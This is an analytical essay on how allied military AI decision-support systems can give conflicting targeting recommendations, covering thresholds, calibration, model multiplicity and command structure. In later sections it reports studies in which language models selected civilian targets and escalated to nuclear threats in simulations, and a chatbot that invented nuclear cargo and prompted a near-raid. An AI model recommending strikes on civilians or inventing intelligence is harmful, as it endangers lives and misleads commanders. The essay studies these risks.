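# Competing recommendations from military AI systems and the fragmentation of decision authority

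## Who decides on the use of force, and where AI recommendations enter

AI decision-support systems analyse military data and offer a commander assessments, targets or courses of action, but a person formally makes the decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews reports of their use by the United States, by Israel in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Two such systems can produce competing recommendations, meaning recommendations about the same situation that a commander cannot both follow.

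In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, the British Royal Marine who directs intelligence policy at NATO, described how this could happen inside the alliance. In his example, two member states each have a national AI model trained on that country's own imagery, with its own labelling conventions and analytical priorities. Each state sends a NATO commander an intelligence report, and the reports contradict each other. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence. Breaking Defense reported his remarks in *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*.

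Suppose one report identifies a row of vehicles under netting as missile launchers and the other identifies them as farm trucks. Each may come with a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. The scores do not help much if the commander does not know what data they are based on. Lynch's remedy was a set of agreed alliance standards. Until those exist, what the commander may do depends on older arrangements that determine who has the right to approve a strike and under whose rules.

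### Command, delegation and national limits

The US military defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over the forces assigned to a mission. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command, which sets the aim and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as the situation changes.

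Decision authority is narrower. It is the recognised right to make a given decision, such as approving a strike, and it carries the duty to answer for the result. Senior commanders rarely exercise all of it themselves. NATO's *AJP-3*, the alliance's doctrine for the conduct of operations, lists mission command among its four key tenets. Under mission command, a superior states the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. In the simplest case, the leader of a platoon caught in an ambush acts at once and reports afterwards. Such delegation is ordinary and long predates AI.

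Rules of engagement are the orders that state when, where and against whom military units may use force. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, which represents all member governments, authorises them when it approves the plan for an operation. A commander at any level can request a change, with reasons, through the chain of command, but only the Council can grant it. A subordinate may therefore have wide freedom to decide how to attack a position but no authority to decide whether that kind of target may be attacked. The rules do not limit the right of self-defence, but member states differ on what that right covers. Some do not let their soldiers use deadly force to protect property, so a commander may have to choose a different contingent to guard a depot.

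A national caveat is a restriction a state places on what its forces may do within a coalition. NATO accepts that every contingent remains subject to its own country's law on the use of force, but asks contingents to declare their caveats early because a caveat can change how the commander carries out the mission. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, likewise states that an Australian commander answers to Australian law and the Australian people, while a coalition partner keeps its own targeting standard. So even if Lynch's commander works out which report to believe, that may not settle whose forces can act on it.

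### The path of one target

Several people work on a target before anyone fires at it. US forces follow a six-step cycle. Eunomia Journal, a civil affairs periodical, lists the first five steps as the commander's objectives; target development and prioritisation; capabilities analysis; the commander's decision and assignment of forces; and mission planning and execution. The sixth is an assessment of the result.

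The commander first sets the objectives, which determine what is worth attacking. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders also set the time, place and context in which their forces may use an AI decision-support system.

Sensors then collect more than people can look at, and software does the first sorting. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such product, Palantir's MetaConstellation. Its image-recognition models find and track vehicles and structures, its language-processing tools read text feeds, and, according to the company, users can write rules that trigger an automatic alert. An intelligence analyst decides whether the netted vehicles deserve a closer look, but chooses only among the detections that the software has let through. A detection that scores below the confidence threshold, the score above which a system treats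 an output as good enough to report or act on, may never reach the analyst's screen.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system could combine intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and nearby civilians' posts about unusual military movement into one assessment, a process called fusion. The system then returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of collateral damage for each. A targeting analyst chooses from the list, but its order is already a recommendation, because staff who are short of time will probably start at the top.

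At this stage the vehicles are only a candidate target. According to the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, staff nominate the target, vet the intelligence behind the nomination, validate the target against the commander's guidance and the law, and add it to a prioritized list. An AI system can supply evidence to the reviewers and propose the ranking, but the reviewers decide whether the target stays on the list.

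Intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser review each target, according to the reservations the United States entered to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). A team in the air operations centre typically drafts the prioritised list, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre then builds the attack plan from it. In a coalition, individual states keep responsibility for part of this work. NATO removed the word "vetting" from the 2021 edition because it considers vetting a national responsibility.

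The analyst in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example next asks the system for ways to strike, and the system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only what is already on station. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the system updates its estimate of collateral damage. The authorising commander, advised by a military lawyer, weighs the chance that the target escapes against the greater harm, and approves or refuses the strike.

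In this constructed example, a person decides at every point, but by the time the commander looks, software has filtered the detections, ranked the targets and worked out the options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgment, when in many instances it appears to diminish it. US policy has concentrated on the weapons at the end of this process. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's principal policy on lethal autonomy, covers weapons systems but not software that only recommends.

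The new products are being built for the earlier steps. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network. Richard and colleagues say it will use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

### The Alberts and Hayes dimensions

An organisation chart would show the approving commander in this story and very little else. David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two researchers on command and control, proposed in 2006 to describe any command arrangement along three dimensions:

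- who holds which decision rights;
- who interacts with whom;
- who has which information.

They treated decision rights as the most basic of these, because their allocation affects both the contacts and the flow of information. They also cared about how these rights are allocated in practice. Habit, training or urgency can lead someone other than the person named in the regulations to make a decision.

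In Lynch's scenario, the decision right seems clear because a NATO commander has to choose. The problems are in the other two dimensions. Both national staffs report to the commander, but the scenario includes no contact between them that might explain the contradiction. Each staff can find out how its own model labels an image, but the commander receives only their conclusions.

Richard and colleagues apply the scheme to AI agents and argue that introducing them shifts all three dimensions at once, often without any explicit decision to reorganise. For instance, an agent that chooses which sources to query determines what information the commander has to reason from. Richard and colleagues also outline a coalition version, in which each ally runs its own system under its own rules of engagement, classification framework and authorisation structure. The national systems send summaries in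 ordinary language to a coalition-level system, which combines them to support joint decisions, and national chains of command carry those decisions out. Lynch's commander knows that the two reports conflict, but in the coalition version the combining system could remove any sign of a conflict before a person reads the result.

### Three meanings of fragmentation

"Fragmentation" of decision authority can refer to quite different situations, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

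Commanders can delegate authority downward. A general might let brigade commanders approve strikes on a certain class of target because an AI system now gives them information that only the general's staff used to have. An order records who now holds the authority, and the general can take it back.

Influence over a decision can be spread across many nodes in a command network. A node is any headquarters, unit, platform or software agent that receives data and can pass on or act on a judgment. The general still signs off on the decision, but the person who wrote the alert rule, the model that ranked the list and the analyst who picked from it all influence the outcome, even though no order gave them a share in the decision. NATO plans to connect many more nodes. According to Știrile ProTV's Romanian summary of *Politico*'s reporting, the alliance wants to move from a linear "kill chain",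 in which information goes from the front line to a decision-maker and back, to a "kill web" that sends sensor data rapidly to weapons and operators. Western officials quoted in the summary expect people to keep choosing what the drones strike.

Even when every authority is clear and every officer is in the right place, allies can decide the same case differently because they follow different rules. For example, when staff cannot tell whether a normally civilian object, such as a farm truck, is helping the enemy's military effort, NATO's targeting doctrine has them presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation against this rule. It holds that customary international law contains no such presumption, and that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows.

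The two positions also differ on a hospital that an enemy uses as a command post while doctors still treat patients there. Under the NATO text the hospital keeps its protected status, whereas the United States holds that military use removes it. If both staffs agree that the netted vehicles were built as farm trucks and that their present use is uncertain, they could still disagree about whether to strike, even with the same image and confidence score. A more accurate model would reduce the number of doubtful cases, but it would not settle what the allies should do about the rest.

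Lynch's scenario does not quite fit here, since his two reports disagree about the facts before anyone applies a rule. In practice, disputes over facts and rules may overlap, because a state that requires more certainty before a strike has a reason to set its systems' thresholds higher. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* extends the concern to weapons that act on their own with another hypothetical case, in which an adversary calibrates provocations so that one ally's systems would respond and another's would not.

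### What the public record contains

There is no public record of two allied AI systems contradicting each other in combat. Breaking Defense presents Lynch's case as hypothetical, and Richard and colleagues call their coalition scenario illustrative. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* describes a possible future engineering risk, in which identical models behave differently on different allies' computers. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which predates all three, warned that faster warfare could leave allied leaders too little time for the negotiation and compromise that their decisions about force depend on.

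The absence of a known case is fairly weak evidence that none has occurred. States would have good reason to keep contradictory intelligence reports secret, and Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the precise role of a decision-support system in a particular use of force.

Older automated systems offer a partial precedent, though the disagreement was between a machine and its own crew. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), coalition forces found in 2003 that targeting systems built for Cold War threats handled non-NATO platforms and captured equipment poorly. Operators learned to distrust high-confidence classifications that did not match what was on the ground.

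The closest recent cases happened within US forces, and the available accounts are second-hand. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific who asked a chatbot to evaluate a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components. Without verifying the finding, the analyst used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence briefing, and senior commanders authorised an interception. Armed personnel were preparing to board when an intervention stopped the raid. The account mentions no recommendation that competed with the briefing.

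In the other case, the US military did hold conflicting information about a target. A US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 civilians, over 120 of them children. Business Today, relaying Bloomberg, reports that years earlier an analyst had flagged in a digital tool that the former naval facility was now a school. Nobody had linked that tool to the main target database, and planners continued to treat the site as a military compound. Apparently nobody with authority over the strike saw both records. Nothing in the account suggests that two AI models gave conflicting recommendations.

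## Why systems given the same data recommend different actions

Suppose two allies receive the same drone image of the vehicles under netting. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the vehicles are either all missile launchers, which both allies may lawfully attack, or all working farm trucks, which neither may. Each ally has an AI decision-support system that estimates p, the probability that the vehicles are a lawful target, and recommends either striking or holding fire. The recommendations can conflict because one system is faulty, but they can also conflict when both systems work exactly as their owners intended.

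### The cost of a wrong strike and of a missed target

If an ally strikes and the vehicles are trucks, it kills farmers, with a loss of Cw. If it holds fire and the vehicles are launchers, it leaves in place weapons that may later fire on its troops, with a loss of Cm. The correct choices have a loss of zero.

The vehicles are trucks with probability 1 − p, so a strike has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × Cm. The strike is the cheaper choice when

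(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm

and rearranging this gives the rule: recommend a strike when p exceeds Cw / (Cw + Cm).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Ally A puts the cost of a wrong strike at 4 times the cost of a missed target, so its threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. Ally B puts it at 19 times, so its threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Suppose both systems estimate p at 0.90 and Cm is 1. Holding fire then has an expected cost of 0.9 for both allies. Ally A's system recommends the strike, because striking has an expected cost of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Ally B's system recommends holding fire, because striking has an expected cost of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9. Both systems have applied the rule correctly, and their recommendations differ only because the allies use different cost ratios.

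Targeting staffs may well never write down such a ratio, and many officers would object to assigning a value to a civilian death at all. But any threshold implies a ratio, which is the threshold divided by one minus the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore raises the ratio from 19 to 99. Allies' thresholds differ partly because their national laws and rules of engagement differ.

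The seriousness of each error also depends on the situation. If the suspected launchers appear ready to fire on a city, Ally B might consider a missed target five times as serious as before. Its ratio would drop from 19 to 3.8 and its threshold to about 0.79, so at 0.90 it would now recommend a strike too. A system that has not received the warning about the city will keep using the old threshold.

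A third option can remove the conflict. Suppose another drone pass would establish what the vehicles are, but would take time and add risk. If the loss from the delay and added risk is below 0.4 on the same scale, both allies do better with the drone pass. If it is between 0.4 and 0.9, Ally A still prefers to strike, while Ally B prefers the drone pass. So whether the allies disagree depends partly on which options their software includes.

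### Prior beliefs

The image alone does not determine p. Suppose the drone's image is nine times as likely if the vehicles are launchers as if they are trucks. The likelihood ratio of the evidence is then 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

A staff that started at a probability of 0.5 had odds of 1 to 1, which the evidence raised to 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. A staff that started at 0.2 had odds of 1 to 4, which rose to 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69. Even if both allies used the lower threshold of 0.80, only the first would recommend a strike. The second would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36, instead of 9, to reach 0.90.

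Both starting probabilities could be reasonable. One staff may have spent weeks tracking a missile brigade into the valley, while the other has mostly seen harvest traffic there. If they pooled what they know, much of the difference between their estimates should disappear. Starting probabilities for rare weapons depend more on judgment, because there are few past cases to base them on. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an adversary conceals its most valuable capabilities, which are often also its rarest.

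Software can contain a prior that nobody chose. A classifier trained on equal numbers of launchers and trucks has, in effect, a prior of 0.5 built into its scores. In a valley where only one netted vehicle in five is a launcher, a launcher score of 0.90 should be read as a probability of 0.69, but an analyst who sees only the score has no way to know this.

### What a score of 0.90 means

So far p has been a true probability, but a system displays a confidence score, which matches the true probability only if the system is calibrated. Suppose Ally B's staff reviews 100 earlier detections that its system scored at 0.90 and finds that 90 were launchers. Ally A's staff does the same for its own system and finds that 75 were. Both systems score the vehicles under netting at 0.90, but Ally A's score corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

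At a probability of 0.75, Ally A should hold fire by its own standards, because a strike has an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 and holding fire has one of 0.75. Its system recommends the strike anyway because its score is above 0.80. Unlike the disagreement over how to weigh the two errors, this is a mistake, and with enough records the staff can correct it by converting each score into the accuracy observed for that score.

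Getting those records is harder in war than in a laboratory. A staff may never learn what was under the netting, especially if it held fire and the vehicles drove away. The correction also holds only for conditions like those in which the staff measured it. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that identifies flooded buildings from overhead images. They note that a model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily perform well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. A launcher detector tested in a desert could likewise perform worse when a unit uses it over farmland, and its scores would not show the drop in accuracy.

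Two well-calibrated systems can still disagree, because calibration describes a group of cases and different systems can group the cases differently. If one in five netted vehicles in the valley is a launcher, a system that ignores the image and gives every one of them a score of 0.20 is perfectly calibrated. A second system, which uses the image and gives these particular vehicles 0.69, is also perfectly calibrated. The second system is more useful because it uses more information, but a commander could not learn that from a certificate of good calibration.

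Probasco and colleagues contrast a system that displays a 90% chance of an uprising with one that displays how often unrest followed in past cases with the same indicators. For the vehicles, the equivalent of the second display would be "75 of 100 similar detections in this region turned out to be launchers." With such a figure from each system, a commander could at least compare the records behind them.

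### Training data, labels and equally accurate models

Major General Lynch listed labelling conventions among the differences between national models. Labels are the names that human annotators attach to training images, and a model learns to reproduce them. Ally A's annotators might write "launcher" on every vehicle built on a certain heavy chassis, including civilian cranes and tankers, while Ally B's annotators use the word only when they can see a launch tube. Ally A's model may then give the same vehicles 0.90 and Ally B's 0.69 without either being wrong, because the first number is the probability that a vehicle has that chassis and the second is the probability that it has a visible launch tube. The strike rule requires the probability that a target is lawful, so Ally A's number is the wrong one to use.

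Agreement on images and labels would still leave a less obvious cause. A set of training data usually does not single out one best model. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for problems in which several models perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions on individual cases. They measure it in two ways:

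- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a developer replaced the chosen model with a single near-equal competitor.
- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one near-equal competitor contradicts the chosen model.

Their smallest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25. The models can only separate cases with a straight line, and no straight line gets all four groups right. Four models each get a different group wrong, so each is 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 cases, a discrepancy of 50%. Every case gets conflicting answers from the four models, so the ambiguity is 100%. All four would tie on a test of overall accuracy, so the test could not help anyone choose between them.

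The more accurate two models are, the less often they can disagree. When the only answers are yes and no, two models disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two launcher detectors that each misclassify 10% of vehicles could disagree on up to 20% of them if they never erred on the same vehicle, or on none if they made exactly the same errors.

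Marx and colleagues also measured the effect in real records of US criminal defendants, from a well-known dataset on reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of the defendants. For 44%, the prediction depended on which of the similarly accurate models the developer chose.

These numbers do not carry over directly to military imagery. They come from simple linear models, and the 17% comes from a deliberate search for the near-equal model that disagreed most. Two allies who built detectors without such a search might well see less disagreement from this cause. But their detectors would probably also differ in data, labels and design, which Marx and colleagues held fixed in their comparison.

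Two models can give the same yes-or-no answers but different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models whose yes-or-no predictions all match, although one estimates the risk in a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Both scores are below every strike threshold discussed here. But a force that sends a drone to inspect anything above 20% would inspect the vehicles only if it used the second model. If it used the first, the person who decides about a strike might never hear of them.

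### Planners that vary from run to run

Two officers who type the same question into the same language model can also get different answers. The model writes an answer piece by piece and normally picks each piece at random from a range of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are.

If a planner recommends a strike in 80% of runs and another drone pass in the other 20%, two staffs that each run it once will get different recommendations 32% of the time. Neither would know that the recommendation can vary unless it ran the planner again.

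The variation can build up in an AI agent, a system that works through many steps and uses the result of each step as the input to the next. If two runs have a 95% chance of making the same choice at each step, and do not rejoin once they part, the chance that they are still on the same path after ten steps is about 60%. In a case that Richard and colleagues call "Two staffs, two plans", two staffs give the same problem to a system that plans a campaign over an extended period. They receive different options, though neither has made an error. The plans also take different amounts of time to complete, so one headquarters may be ready to act while the other is still waiting. Each plan might pass a review on its own merits. Richard and colleagues argue that to evaluate the planner itself, testers have to measure how widely its plans vary.

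Memory also causes divergence, but more slowly. An agent that retains information from earlier sessions keeps its own inferences along with the original observations. If two headquarters installed identical copies of a planner, the copies could treat the same image differently a month later, even though both would still have the same version number.

Conflicts can arise even within one plan. In another case, "Three cooks, one broth", a planning system hands supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each returns a sound answer, but the answers are based on different positions and timings for the same forces. For the netted vehicles, the strike plan might need a drone overhead until noon while the collection plan moves it elsewhere at ten. Staff officers used to work out such details with one another and would probably have caught the conflict.

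Richard and colleagues constructed these cases as hypotheticals. They say they inferred the difficulties mainly from the properties of agents and did not test them empirically. Other researchers have measured how much language models vary on military questions, but mostly in single answers rather than long chains of steps.

### One sensor counted twice

False agreement can be as harmful as open conflict. Suppose the drone's image reaches the coalition headquarters twice, in separate reports from Ally A and Ally B. Each report describes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The software that fuses the reports treats them as independent, so it multiplies 9 by 9 and turns even prior odds into odds of 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. This exceeds both allies' thresholds.

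The correct figure is still 0.90, because there was only one observation. At 0.90, Ally B should hold fire. The coalition system now recommends a strike to both allies, while Ally B's own system, working from the image alone, recommends against it. The coalition's number is likely to look better to a hurried commander because it seems to rest on two sources.

Initial scepticism offers little protection. A staff with a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by 81 and arrive at a probability of 0.95, just above Ally B's threshold, although the evidence supports only 0.69.

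Most real cases probably lie between full independence and plain repetition. Ally B's analysts may have noticed something in the image that Ally A's missed, so their report adds a little evidence. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined odds are 18 to 1, a probability of just under 0.95. To combine the reports correctly, the fusing software needs information about where each one came from and what it adds. Richard and colleagues expect national systems to send a coalition system summaries in ordinary language, which can easily leave out the source. They also warn that an error can gain authority from each agent that passes it on.

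A looser form of double counting occurs when one sensor sends far more data than the others. Probasco and colleagues note that a platform can flood the data stream with data from a single area, leading both people and computers to give that source too much weight.

### How often language models disagree

Language models are moving into military planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operational plans with them, initially for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Since 2024, researchers have compared how these models respond to military and crisis scenarios. They used publicly available models, so the results indicate how far recommendations can diverge but do not measure any system that a military has fielded.

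*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The researchers described a confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait to five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and prompted each for open-ended advice to the US president. Each simulation produced 20 answers to the same prompt, and the researchers ran 20 simulations per model. Software then scored every pair of answers for inconsistency, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones.

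To interpret the inconsistency scores, the researchers altered unrelated texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning, and all five models showed such differences. Lowering the temperature reduced the inconsistency, but the OpenAI models still varied in substance at 0.2. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes the most likely continuation, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning produced about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2 did.

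Different recommendations do not always conflict, though. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for automated ship defences and permission to use non-lethal force. A government could follow most of the advice in both. Because the score measures how much the texts differ, it probably overstates how often a president would have to choose between them.

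Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem because a model has to pick one option. A recent example is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a nuclear-policy test by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, one of the contractors on Thunderforge. Its 151 scenarios vary which country has to decide. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios a model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

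All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, but even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would repeat it in all five runs on only about 44% of prompts. It is more troubling that at least four runs agreed on only 67% of prompts, so on the remaining third no answer came up more than three times. A staff that asked once about one of those crises would have received something close to a coin toss between options that can be as far apart as a threat and an attack. The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run, so some of the variation may come from a preference for a particular position, such as the first option on the list.

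The models also differed clearly from one another. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models differed by more than chance would explain. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, so those two must have given different answers at least 15% of the time, and possibly much more often. Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%, and also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9%, a combination that averages would hide.

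Disagreement depended heavily on the subject. Ten of the 28 pairs differed on arms control, and five differed on how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme. None differed on whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test by many of the same researchers, had similar results. It gave seven models 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, which became 66,473 questions once country names were filled in. The models differed to a statistically significant degree only on escalation, where Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended more forceful action than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models from the same developer also differed, with the small version of Llama 3.1 choosing force at a 26% higher rate than the larger one. As with the extra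 drone pass, the available options affected the recommendation. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards escalation when it had two options but not when it had three, in which case it mostly chose a threat of force.

The advice also varied with the country receiving it, which may be more relevant to allies who share a model. In the 2025 test, when given two options, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and to the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. In the 2026 test, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was the acting state. These differences could be sensible, since states face different circumstances, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot judge this from their design. But two allies could enter the same crisis into the same software, each under its own name, and receive different recommendations.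 Wording also had an effect, as three of the eight models in the 2026 test chose nuclear options more often after the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used longer simulations, in which frontier models made several moves in a nuclear crisis. The models differed markedly in how far they escalated and how much their behaviour varied. All of them made nuclear threats, but their willingness to carry them out differed sharply. None offered even a symbolic concession when it was losing. A staff that consulted all of these models would have received many options for escalating and no proposal to concede anything.

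Drinkall's study is the closest to the decision about the netted vehicles because it examines what the models chose to attack. He ran 90 simulations of a developing conflict, set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90. All three models sometimes chose civilian targets, in breach of the legal duty to distinguish them from military ones. They also tolerated more civilian harm as the crisis went on, with the average casualty value attached to their targets rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

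Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a legal and moral risk profile. That seems right as a description of the outcome, but the cause cannot be determined from the counts alone. LLaMA-3.1 could have selected more civilian strikes because its training left it with something like a low threshold (a low Cw in the worked example), or because it more often mistook civilian objects for military ones (an inflated p). Both produce the same recommendation, but correcting the first would require a decision about values, while correcting the second would require better identification.

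### Which differences engineering can reduce

Allies could start by having their systems report the probability separately from the recommendation. If one system assigns the vehicles a probability of 0.90 and the other assigns 0.69, the staffs have a factual disagreement to investigate. If both assign 0.90 and still recommend different actions, better identification software will not resolve the difference.

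Double counting and poor calibration are plain errors, and engineers can do more to fix them than to fix the other causes of disagreement. Reports can record which sensor produced their data, and staffs can check scores against known outcomes where these are available. Labels need agreed definitions. Defining "launcher" is mostly clerical work, but defining "lawful target" is a legal question on which the allies may not agree. Differences in priors should narrow as allies share what they have seen, although secrecy and the scarcity of past cases limit how far.

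Predictive multiplicity is harder to eliminate. According to Marx and colleagues, developers can avoid it only by changing the data, the class of models or the constraints. A developer who cannot do that can still measure it and mark the cases on which models with nearly equal performance disagree. If the netted vehicles are one of those cases, there is good reason to send another drone, because their classification depends on which model someone happened to install.

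Developers can reduce a language model's variation from run to run by lowering the temperature, though the results of Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that ordinary changes in wording would bring some of it back. Making a planner give the same answer every time also does not make that answer better. It may be more useful to run the planner many times and show the commander how often it recommends each action.

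Training can also change how readily a model recommends force. Jensen and colleagues (2025) propose that institutions fine-tune models to fit their own doctrine. But someone has to decide what to tune the model towards, and two allies with different laws and tolerance for civilian deaths may decide differently. Better sensors would leave fewer cases between 0.80 and 0.95, where Ally A strikes and Ally B does not. In the cases that remain, asking Ally B to strike at 0.90 means asking it to treat a wrong strike as less than nine times as bad as a missed launcher, and no test of the software can establish whether it should.

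## The case for moving AI-supported decisions to lower levels of command

When two AI systems disagree about vehicles under netting, someone has to choose between their recommendations, possibly before the vehicles drive off. Many officers and researchers want the commander nearest the vehicles to make that choice. In most Western armies, the levels of command rise from platoon through company, battalion, brigade and division to corps. A company commander, usually a captain with somewhat more than a hundred soldiers, may have a drone over the area while the division's staff are still waiting for a report.

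### Local knowledge, cut links and small staffs

The argument for moving decisions to lower levels of command is much older than drones. In August 1915 Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment, received an order to stay forward and protect a neighbouring corps. By then the situation had changed and his regiment had been withdrawing for hours, but division headquarters still reprimanded him. Roger McDermott, who edited and translated Svechin's account, tells the story for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During a night withdrawal later that month, with communications disrupted, Svechin largely left the movement to his battalion commanders, and the regiment reached its new line in good order.

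Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, apply the same principle to AI. They argue that mission command works best when the flow of information is deliberately unequal, with a lot of data going up from the field and a small amount of selected guidance coming back. They cite research that found that more information improves decisions up to a point, then makes them worse.

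AI would select information for commanders in two steps. The first, condensation, turns drone footage, reports and messages into a structured database. The second, distillation, picks out what a particular commander needs, based on a few questions the commander has set in advance. A battalion commander who might have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges would instead get one message saying that the main supply route is blocked and recommending another, and would still decide what to do.

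Matei and Reed offer little direct evidence that AI moves authority to lower levels of command. In their fictional opening scene, a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut gets an alert and has a ravine shelled, but the captain only requests the strike. They also cite a simulation by students at the US Military Academy. AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7, but a general with the same software might have saved as much time.

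A stronger argument is that enemies can cut the links between headquarters and their forces. In Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, says that a conventional command post on the Ukrainian front survives for minutes. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a defence think tank in London, adds that Western systems process data at a few central headquarters, and that adversaries have noticed. Chinese doctrine calls for breaking the connections between such headquarters and their forces. Even a headquarters deep underground has to exchange data with aircraft and ground units that are far easier to reach. The Australian Army Research Centre says that jamming in Ukraine is continuous, although some part of the radio spectrum is always available.

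A captain who needs headquarters' permission to strike has no practical authority to do so when headquarters cannot be reached. Until recently, a captain given that authority in advance would have had to act without headquarters' analysis. Smaller models may change this. The company Royce GEO has field-tested portable computers that download satellite images through Starlink and run a slimmed-down version of its object-recognition software. If the link failed, the computers could presumably keep analysing the images they already had, though these would soon be out of date.

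Benjamin Jensen, a US Army reserve officer and one of the researchers behind the nuclear benchmark, argues in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* that AI could let a smaller military staff do the same work. He thinks Napoleon would recognise the layout of a modern staff. Armies have kept adding people to handle more information, with smaller and smaller gains, and the resulting command posts are easy to find and hit. AI agents could combine intelligence, draft plans and generate options for the smaller team.

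Jensen's team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) tested staff designs on three scenarios: a blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and an island landing. The best design had people and agents revise the plan continuously, and it outperformed the alternatives with each AI model the team used. The study compared ways to organise a staff, and a small team with good agents could work for a captain or for a general who keeps every approval. Jensen also warns that many users let a model replace their own critical thinking, and that general-purpose models contain more knowledge of pop culture than of war.

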